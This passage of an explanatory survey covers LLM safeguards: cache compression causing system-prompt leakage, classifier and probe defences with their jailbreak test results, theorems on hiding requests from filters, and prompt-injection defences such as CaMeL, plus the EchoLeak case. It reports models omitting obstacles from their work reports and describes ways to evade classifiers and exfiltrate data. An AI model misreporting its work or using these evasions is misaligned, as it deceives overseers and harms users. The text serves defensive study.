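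Chen and colleagues first measured ordinary instruction-following, using 541 prompts with requirements that a program can verify. As compression increased, compliance fell at very different rates for different types of instruction. When a prompt contained several instructions, the models almost always obeyed a requirement about language at low compression, but compliance with it fell quickly at higher compression. Some instructions lose their effect more easily because a few tokens carry much of their meaning. This does not fully explain the results, since compliance also fell sooner for prompts with several instructions than for prompts with one. The researchers attribute the rest to *eviction bias*, meaning that a compression method drops more of one instruction than of another.

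### The leakage test

To study this bias in a security setting, Chen and colleagues built system prompts from two parts. The *defense* told the model not to disclose its instructions and to answer any question about them with a fixed refusal. The *directive* set requirements for ordinary replies. They then tested the model with requests to which the directive applied and requests that plainly asked it to repeat its instructions. For the latter, they measured leakage as the share of the directive's text that reappeared in the reply in the same order. If a directive has 50 words and the reply repeats 40 of them in order, the score is 0.8.

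With the defense placed first, the models still followed the directive well even at very high compression. Leakage was minimal when the cache was nearly complete but rose with compression, most sharply with StreamingLLM. An operator who tested only whether the assistant followed the directive would have seen little change at settings where the defense had already failed.

At very high compression, leakage fell again because the cache held too little of the directive for the model to reproduce it, as in the last row of the example above, although the defense had not recovered. The most dangerous settings are therefore in the middle of the range, and a tester who compares only an uncompressed cache with an extremely compressed one could miss the leak.

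Swapping the two parts, so that the directive came first and the defense last, made directive-following decline very quickly. The results did not exactly reverse, and the extent of the reversal depended on the eviction method and the model. Placing the most important rule last may help with methods that favor recent text, but a builder who does not know the host's method cannot rely on this.

Dropping the same share of each of the two parts was not enough either. K-Norm came closest to doing this but performed badly on both measures because it dropped the wrong tokens within each part.

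The test also had limits. In a separate experiment with longer prompts, the original defense was too weak even with a full cache, so the researchers used a more emphatic one. With that defense, results at 1,000 to 2,000 words resembled those for short prompts, but at 3,000 to 4,000 words the models leaked their instructions even without compression. Builders can partly avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the system prompt.

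Chen and colleagues compressed only fixed prompts, but they expect similar trouble when a host evicts cache entries during a conversation. The system prompt is then the oldest text in the cache, so a method that favors recent tokens would tend to drop it first. Chen and colleagues also did not test requests for harmful content. Trained refusals are probably less exposed than rules that exist only in the prompt, because they are stored in the weights, which eviction does not change.

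### Protecting instructions in the cache

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the total compression unchanged. The simpler one is a list of tokens that the method may never drop. They put the core of the defense on it, which forbids disclosure and specifies the refusal. Those tokens use up part of the budget, and beyond 70% compression they no longer fit.

The other remedy, *fair eviction*, makes the host keep the same share of each instruction. If two instructions have $n_X$ and $n_Y$ tokens and the method keeps $b_X$ and $b_Y$ of them, then

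$$\frac{b_X}{n_X} = \frac{b_Y}{n_Y}$$

In the 200-token example, dropping half the entries would leave about 30 tokens of the secrecy rule and 70 of the task instructions. The original method still chooses which tokens to keep, but separately within each instruction.

The researchers scored each remedy by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the reduction in leakage. A score of 0.2 could mean, for instance, that leakage fell by 0.4 with no change in accuracy. These are the averages over compression levels from 40% to 70%, with the defense first:

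| Method | Whitelist, Llama3 | Whitelist, Qwen2.5 | Fair eviction, Llama3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Every average gain is positive, but only StreamingLLM improved greatly on both models with both remedies. In five of the 20 cases, the reported spread is larger than the gain. Fair eviction with K-Norm made Qwen2.5 very slightly worse over a wider range of compression levels. Both remedies add some work when the host compresses the prompt, but in a test with H2O, generation times with and without them stayed within 7% of each other.

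Fair eviction requires someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends, and it treats all instructions as equally important, though a safety rule may deserve more than its proportional share. Only the host can make either change, because the application builder has no access to the cache. At most, the builder can ask whether the host evicts entries and run the leakage test at the settings in use.

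The invented refusal contract above required the host to store the KV cache at 16 bits. A host could drop half the entries, keep the rest at 16 bits, and still meet that condition. For any rule that depends on the system prompt, the contract also needs the assumption that the cache holds an entry for every token of the prompt.

### When a product's instructions supply the safety property

Developers sometimes use instructions to correct a weakness in their own models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch post of November 2026, reports that in two tests both models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the behavior under "Blocker Deception".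 According to the card's overview, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations.

The improvement depends on both the model and its instructions. OpenAI serves the same GPT-6.2 weights everywhere, but a company that builds its own coding agent on the model starts without the instructions OpenAI added to Codex. Its agent may report a task as finished without mentioning that a test file was missing. A manager who has seen candid reports in Codex has no reason to expect the omission, because both products use the same model name.

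The company could write similar instructions, but it would have to measure their effect in its own agent. Its tools, template and the rest of its system prompt differ from those in Codex, and McCauley and colleagues found that models differ widely in how they respond to a given rule. Reporting obstacles also resembles one of the requirements that models in their benchmark often failed to meet. When the system prompt told models to retain specified details from a record and the user pushed against this, they complied only 68.7% of the time.

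Instructions left over from an earlier model could also interfere. According to *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI says the model writes more concisely by default and suggests revisiting prompts that ask for brevity. An old instruction to keep reports short might well lead the model to leave out obstacles, although OpenAI's guidance is about style and includes no test of this.

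The company can find out by running the same set of blocked tasks with and without its instructions and recording the omission rate each time. The rate without them is the one to expect if someone later shortens the system prompt, a template drops it, or the host evicts it from the cache.

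## Adding classifiers before, during and after generation

A rule in the system prompt works only if the model that writes the reply follows it. A classifier gives the host a second judgment. It scores the text for harm, and the surrounding software blocks or stops the reply when the score reaches a threshold. The main kinds differ in what they read, when they can act and what they cost:

| Kind | What it reads | When it can act | Cost |
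|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The prompt | Before the reply starts | A second model runs over the prompt |
| Output classifier | The reply | At any token of the reply, or at its end | A second model runs over the reply |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt, then the reply together with the prompt | Before and during the reply, or at its end | A second model runs over both |
| Activation probe | The guarded model's internal state | At any token of the prompt or reply | Almost nothing |

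An *activation probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that reads the numbers the guarded model computes internally for each token. The model computes these activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own calculation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion. A builder who calls a closed model can't read its activations, and so can add only the other three kinds of classifier.

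### Judging the prompt and the reply separately

Anthropic's first system of this kind used an input classifier and an output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trained them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model wrote training examples for each entry, and other software translated, paraphrased and disguised them. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new data.

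The output classifier estimates at every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the host can stop a reply while it is still streaming to the user.

Two results from this work are often quoted together but come from different versions of the system. In over 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on a prototype, no participant got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for normal use. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

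In further testing, Cunningham's team found attacks that exploited the split between the input and output classifiers. In one group, the attacker scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking parts of a long prompt. In the other, the model disguised its reply, sometimes so well that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Each classifier worked only if the harmful meaning was visible in its own half of the conversation. Like the unsafe pairs of capabilities in Spera's theorem, this failure has two prerequisites.

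Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. The wide gap between those two scores suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

### Judging them together

The exchange classifier removes the assumption by scoring the prompt first and then each new batch of the reply in the context of the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the separate classifiers by paying outsiders to break both. Participants had to find a single strategy that extracted answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it extracted answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

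Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older, separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, from 19 to 9 per million queries. In four attacks on the separate classifiers, attackers got answers to all eight questions, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each attack. One attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

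The direction of the result is plausible, but the numbers are small. If both systems had the same true rate, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would fall in the smaller test by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers do not think this matters much, because robustness in the earlier work depended mainly on the classifier. The old output classifier was also a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so part of the gain may come from using a more capable model rather than from reading both halves of the exchange together.

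The table compares all four systems in the study. The intervals are calculated from the counts as if each query were an independent attempt, but attackers learn from one query to the next, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output | 13 in 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
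| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

All four intervals overlap, so the counts do not establish a ranking. The costs differ by far more than chance could explain, so the evidence for the savings is stronger.

### Cascades and probes

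A *cascade* saves money by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the first flags. If the first costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share f of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting $c_2$ to 1 gives $C = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, with 77% of the compute in the first stage. A probe makes $c_1$ almost zero. The final system's probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so $C$ falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the two-stage cascade's. Together with newer models and software improvements, this reduced compute more than 40-fold relative to the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if it handled Claude Opus 4's traffic.

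The first stage can afford many false alarms, since a flag only sends the exchange to a better judge. It cannot afford many misses, because the second stage never receives what the first lets through. For exchanges that do go on, the final system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe's score with the external classifier's beat using either score alone on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe and the external classifier ranked those exchanges less similarly than two external classifiers did, so their mistakes overlapped less. The researchers chose the best mixing weights on the test data, which inflates the result somewhat, but equal weights did nearly as well. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

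Training a probe to judge unfinished text takes some care. The label says only whether the whole exchange was harmful, yet a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening toward 50%. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training loss at each position t by

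$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ sets how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. With scores of −4, −4 and 3 and $\tau = 1$, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the worst false alarm, which suits streaming because a single false alarm ends the reply.

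In a trial from December 2025 to January 2026, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries in real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic contrasts this with 0.38% for the original design. Probes do not explain the drop, because the cascade without probes had already reached 0.036%, and the researchers' own version of the separate classifiers had reached 0.073%.

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work, and no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak here is one that gets answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The two-stage cascade had passed the same test, but experts outside the paid program later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the test's participants do not represent the strongest attackers. In February 2026, *Boundary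 Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because classifiers that judge each interaction separately are hard to defend against such an attack.

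Google reached a similar design while working on input classifiers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because many probes average over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 10 neighboring tokens score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, which looks harmless, but the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens is 5. Probes that used this kind of maximum did better on long prompts.

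The cascade has two thresholds. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends everything in between to a language model. With the language model handling 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error rate than the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

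### Where to set the threshold

The 0.05% rate applies only to one model, one month and one subject, and later Anthropic models have had much stricter settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 at its June launch sent some queries to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and these safeguards covered more subjects. Anthropic had also deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin, the harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block to be surer of catching harmful ones.

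Anthropic then tightened some safeguards and loosened others. When Fable 5 returned in July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had led to US export controls on the model. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had expected the launch settings to block many legitimate biologists but judged the possible harm from misuse to be worse. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

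A contract for a classifier has to state the subjects covered, the threshold, and the false-positive and detection rates at that threshold. A builder whose users are mostly biologists should measure the false-positive rate on those users' requests, because an average over all traffic hides a high rate in a small group.

### What a classifier assumes

A classifier adds three assumptions to the stack. One is that it reads the same text as the model, which can be false when the two tokenize text differently or cut off long inputs at different points. A probe largely avoids this problem because it reads the model's internal activations.

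The host may also fail to stop the reply in time, because a classifier that checks the reply in batches always runs slightly behind the model. If it checks b tokens at a time and takes d seconds while the model writes v tokens per second, the user may receive about $b + vd$ tokens after harmful content begins. With batches of 20 tokens, a delay of 0.25 seconds and a speed of 80 tokens per second, the user may receive about 40 tokens. Averaging scores over several tokens, as the Anthropic probe does, can add a little more delay. The host can hold back that many tokens until they pass the check, though this makes the user wait briefly. If the reply contains a command, the host should hold the whole command until it passes, because stopping the text afterwards does not undo the action.

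This assumption failed during the 2025 tests, when a software fault delivered up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised a flag. The fault made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers must attack the surrounding software as well as the classifier. The later team also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks. In its test on stored exchanges, the team counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised a flag at any point, even after much of the harmful text. It notes that this may understate the attackers' success.

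The third assumption applies to probes. A probe is trained to detect harm from one model's activations, and a new version may represent the same prompt differently. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the old probes on the new versions. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

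Quantization did little damage, lowering the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases and never to below 0.70. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the AUC fell that much in 43% of cases, or 54% when the base model was also quantized. Probes for personal data degraded most, with large drops in 57% of cases over all updates, compared with 36% for probes that detect harmful requests. New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was still in the activations but the old probes no longer decoded it correctly.

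A probe can also fail while its AUC stays the same, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Suppose that harmless prompts have an average score of 0 and harmful ones 2.97, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped distribution. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of the harmless prompts. If an update moves every score by the same amount, the results are:

| Shift in all scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
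|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 74% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 36% | 0.98 |

Real updates produce errors of this size. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public updates of open models. When Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model became an instruction-following one, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In a later update from one instruction-following version to the next, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006. Over 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in the other seven. Some updates changed the prompt format as well as the weights, so the weights may not be the only cause.

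Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine tests where the researchers tried it. The reset needs no new labels, but it does not guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral base model, that rate fell from 39.6% to 35.1%. The reset also requires a trustworthy set of prompts. When the researchers replaced 1% of the set with harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the reset probe missed at least 98% of harmful prompts.

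The two studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and neither tested a probe inside a cascade. In a cascade, a rise in scores would send more traffic to the second stage, and the host would notice the larger bill. A drop in scores would keep harmful exchanges from reaching the second stage, and the host might not notice because the bill would go down.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

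*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, however well a host maintains them. The paper considers an untrusted model behind a prompt filter with much less computing power. Its main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. A filter that accepts 99.9% of the innocent prompts would then accept practically the same share of the harmful ones.

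The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which its sender can create quickly but which takes anyone else a set amount of computing to solve. In the classic version, the solver has to compute

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

by squaring r a total of t times, one after another. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that extra processors cannot speed this up. The sender built n from two secret prime numbers, p and q, and can therefore shrink the exponent first:

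$$e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1), \qquad s = r^e \bmod n$$

For example, let n = 55 = 5 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The sender reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 24 and reaches 16 in five multiplications. If t is in the billions, the solver needs billions of squarings, while the sender's work barely grows.

In the proof, the puzzle's solution is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The encrypted text looks random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle. Innocent prompts also contain randomness, since a writer can phrase the same thing in many ways. The construction hides the encrypted request in those choices of phrasing. The filter lacks the computing power to recover the request, but the model has enough to recover it and carry it out.

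This theorem requires the gap in computing power. Two other versions hold even when the filter has more power than the model, as long as the filter runs in polynomial time (the usual standard for feasible computing). In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. Both versions require a model that cooperates with attackers.

A separate theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the reply. For every model, there is a second model whose replies are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But the proof constructs both the second model and the standard of harm, which classifies a reply as harmful because of what is hidden in a puzzle inside it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters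 are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. The theorem is most relevant to replies whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

All of these theorems state that unfilterable models exist, but they do not show that a typical model is one of them. The main construction needs a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys the contents. The paper concedes that such a model may be contrived, but notes that contrived weaknesses have been exploited before. In 2016, a thief used a seemingly theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal over $60 million. The gap in computing power certainly exists in practice, since a filter is useful partly because it needs little computing power. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applies the same idea to filters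 in deployed products.

A host can narrow the gap in several ways. It can run a classifier about as capable as the model, in which case the main theorem no longer applies. Kramár and colleagues say this could double the cost, and Ball and colleagues would ask how the host can trust the classifier. The host can also screen the model's reply. In the Anthropic tests, requests that the attacker had scattered across a prompt often became detectable once the model began to reply, and a filter that reads only prompts cannot use that evidence. A third option is a probe, which reads the model's internal computation. Ball and colleagues' conclusion does not cover probes, because it is limited to filters outside the model's architecture and weights. A probe could still miss a hidden request, since a model built to deceive might also disguise its activations.

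The Anthropic counts instead measure how much work it takes to get past a particular filter on a particular model. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies widely. Of two models released six months apart, one took its experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of harmful request.

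## Enforcing permissions and data flow outside the model

Trained priorities, system prompt rules and classifiers all depend on some model recognizing an attack. An operator can instead assume that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, and limit what a misled model can do.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this may be necessary. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives both as one text, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", after the *confused deputy*, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.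 He doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Attacks still succeed. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

### Limiting what an agent may do

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The shop's assistant answers questions about one customer's parcels, so the operator can give it a database account that reads that customer's orders and nothing else. An attacker who fully controls the model then gains only what that account allows.

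Permissions can also shrink as the model reads. David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. In symbols,

$$P_{\text{now}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap \bigcap_{d \in D} P_d$$

Here $P_{\text{user}}$ is the set of actions the user may take, $D$ is everything the model has read in the session, and $P_d$ is the set of actions open to whoever wrote item $d$ in $D$. Suppose an employee may open support tickets, look up orders and issue refunds, while a stranger who emails the shop may only open a ticket. Once the employee's agent has read the stranger's email, the agent may only open a ticket. The rule is easy to enforce but restrictive, since answering the email may well require looking up an order.

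The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises operators to check permissions at every call. Otherwise, an attacker can exploit an approval that the system gave at startup and never revisited. It also recommends that credentials expire when the job ends, that agents have no write access to logs, and that operators use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

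The operating system can enforce limits on files and network traffic. A coding agent might run in a sandbox that holds only a copy of the project and can contact only one package server. An agent that followed planted instructions could still damage the copy, but it could not reach the employee's other files.

For actions that are costly or hard to undo, the agencies want a person to approve each one in advance. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This matters even without an attacker. According to GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), in August 2026 an AI assistant reserved classes at an Australian gym outside the permitted booking period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. An approval step would have given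 the user a chance to stop it. A check in the booking system would have been safer, since a user who wants a place might approve the change.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that relying on people to approve actions gives up the full automation that agents offer. People may also approve requests out of habit if an agent asks too often, so an operator should require approval only for the few actions that need it.

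### EchoLeak: how data got past several layers

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), that let an outsider make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow instructions hidden in the email. The data could then leave the company without anyone clicking a link.

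Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the attack got past each safeguard:

| Layer | Its job | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Block text that tries to instruct Copilot | Such text looks different from a request to a colleague |
| Retrieval | Find text relevant to the question | Outsiders' text can safely share a prompt with internal documents |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from the reply | The filter recognizes every way of writing a link |
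| Reply display | Show the answer to the employee | The application contacts other sites only after a click |
| List of approved domains | Stop the application from loading content from other sites | An approved domain never passes requests on to an unapproved one |

In the contract terms used earlier, the classifier and the link filter violated their guarantees because they missed what they were supposed to catch. The domain list met its guarantee, but the defense still failed because a trusted Microsoft service acted as a confused deputy and forwarded the request, so testing the list alone would have found nothing wrong.

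Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on June 11. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the missed kind of link and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some cases. Stripping links blocks one way of leaking data. Excluding outside messages also excludes any instructions they contain, but Copilot's answers may then omit relevant emails.

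The difference matters because similar leaks have occurred before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak in the same product, which required the user to click and which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail, and which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. OpenAI's servers sent the outgoing request, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network could have missed it. Network limits therefore have to apply wherever the agent's requests originate.

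### CaMeL, step by step

A more general defense records that a piece of text came from internal documents and refuses to send it outside, however the request is written. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) works this way. It builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to separate the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text.

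Suppose a shop manager tells an agent, "Summarize today's complaints and email the summary to Dana."

1. The *planner*, a model that sees only this request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the complaints, has them summarized, and emails the result to Dana.
2. The *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the complaints and stores them in a variable. The planner never sees them.
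3. To get the summary, the interpreter calls the *reader*, a separate model that has no tools. It stores the reader's answer in another variable.
4. The interpreter labels each variable with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the arguments with a policy, and refuses the call if they conflict.

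If the interpreter computes a value v from the inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the labels can combine as follows:

$$\text{sources}(v) = \bigcup_i \text{sources}(a_i), \qquad \text{readers}(v) = \bigcap_i \text{readers}(a_i)$$

For example, suppose Dana and the manager may read the complaints, but only the manager may read the supplier price list. Then only the manager may read a summary of both. A policy that allows emails only to people permitted to read their contents would stop the interpreter from sending Dana that summary.

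Suppose one complaint contains a planted instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The reader may follow it and write anything into the summary, but it cannot send email, and the program has no step that fetches the customer list. Untrusted data cannot add a tool call to the program, a property called *control-flow integrity*.

Control-flow integrity is not enough when the program takes an important value from untrusted text. If the manager asks for a reply to "the address given in the complaint", an attacker can supply a different address without changing the program. Only the labels and the policy can stop that. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how often each defence matters in simulated banking tasks. In 97 of 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in the plan for that task. In the other 47, the attack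 could be carried out through the plan itself.

### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel settings, with attacks planted in the data. Two teams that developed alternatives to CaMeL reran it. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the whole benchmark, and Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each.

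| Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, whole benchmark | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2, no policies | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, banking, MiMo-v2.5, no policies | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

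The security results are consistent, although they leave out the attacked banking runs that did not finish. The completion rates are less certain because the run on the whole benchmark used an adapted version of CaMeL, and with only 16 different banking tasks, the margin of error on the 38% is about 27 points. Still, turning on the policies roughly halved the number of completed banking tasks with both models. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, so a less rigid design may lose fewer tasks.

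Some of these losses are unavoidable because the task requires the agent to act on untrusted text, for example by paying a bill described in a file. Others arise because the planner commits to a program before it sees any data. For example, it cannot know which tools the items on a to-do list will require before the list is read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) measured this second kind of loss by running CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The operator also has to document the exact structure of every tool's output, because the planner must write code to handle results it has not seen.

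The design also requires more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A related system, Fides, needed 29.6 times as many, because it calls its planner again with the full history at every step.

### Where the tracking stops

A data-flow guarantee holds only where the interpreter tracks the data. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and then changes it to "not rich" if an account balance is low. When the balance is low, the interpreter marks the flag as secret because the change depended on the balance. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the flag stays public. The program may then send the flag to anyone, revealing that the balance is high.

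CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the interpreter, where nothing carries labels. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it. An attacker cannot directly request programs that leak this way, because the planner reads no untrusted text, and no attack succeeded in the reruns with policies on. But because of these gaps, CaMeL's protection is not proven. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and gave computer-checked proofs that it satisfies a form of noninterference.

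Untrusted data can also influence which of the planned steps run. If a program pays invoices that match an order and asks the manager about the rest, a forged invoice can trigger a payment. This is called *branch steering*, and control-flow integrity permits it because both branches were in the plan. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially vulnerable, since their plans must anticipate many possible screens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an attack that altered the screen's contents succeeded even when two models checked the screen separately.

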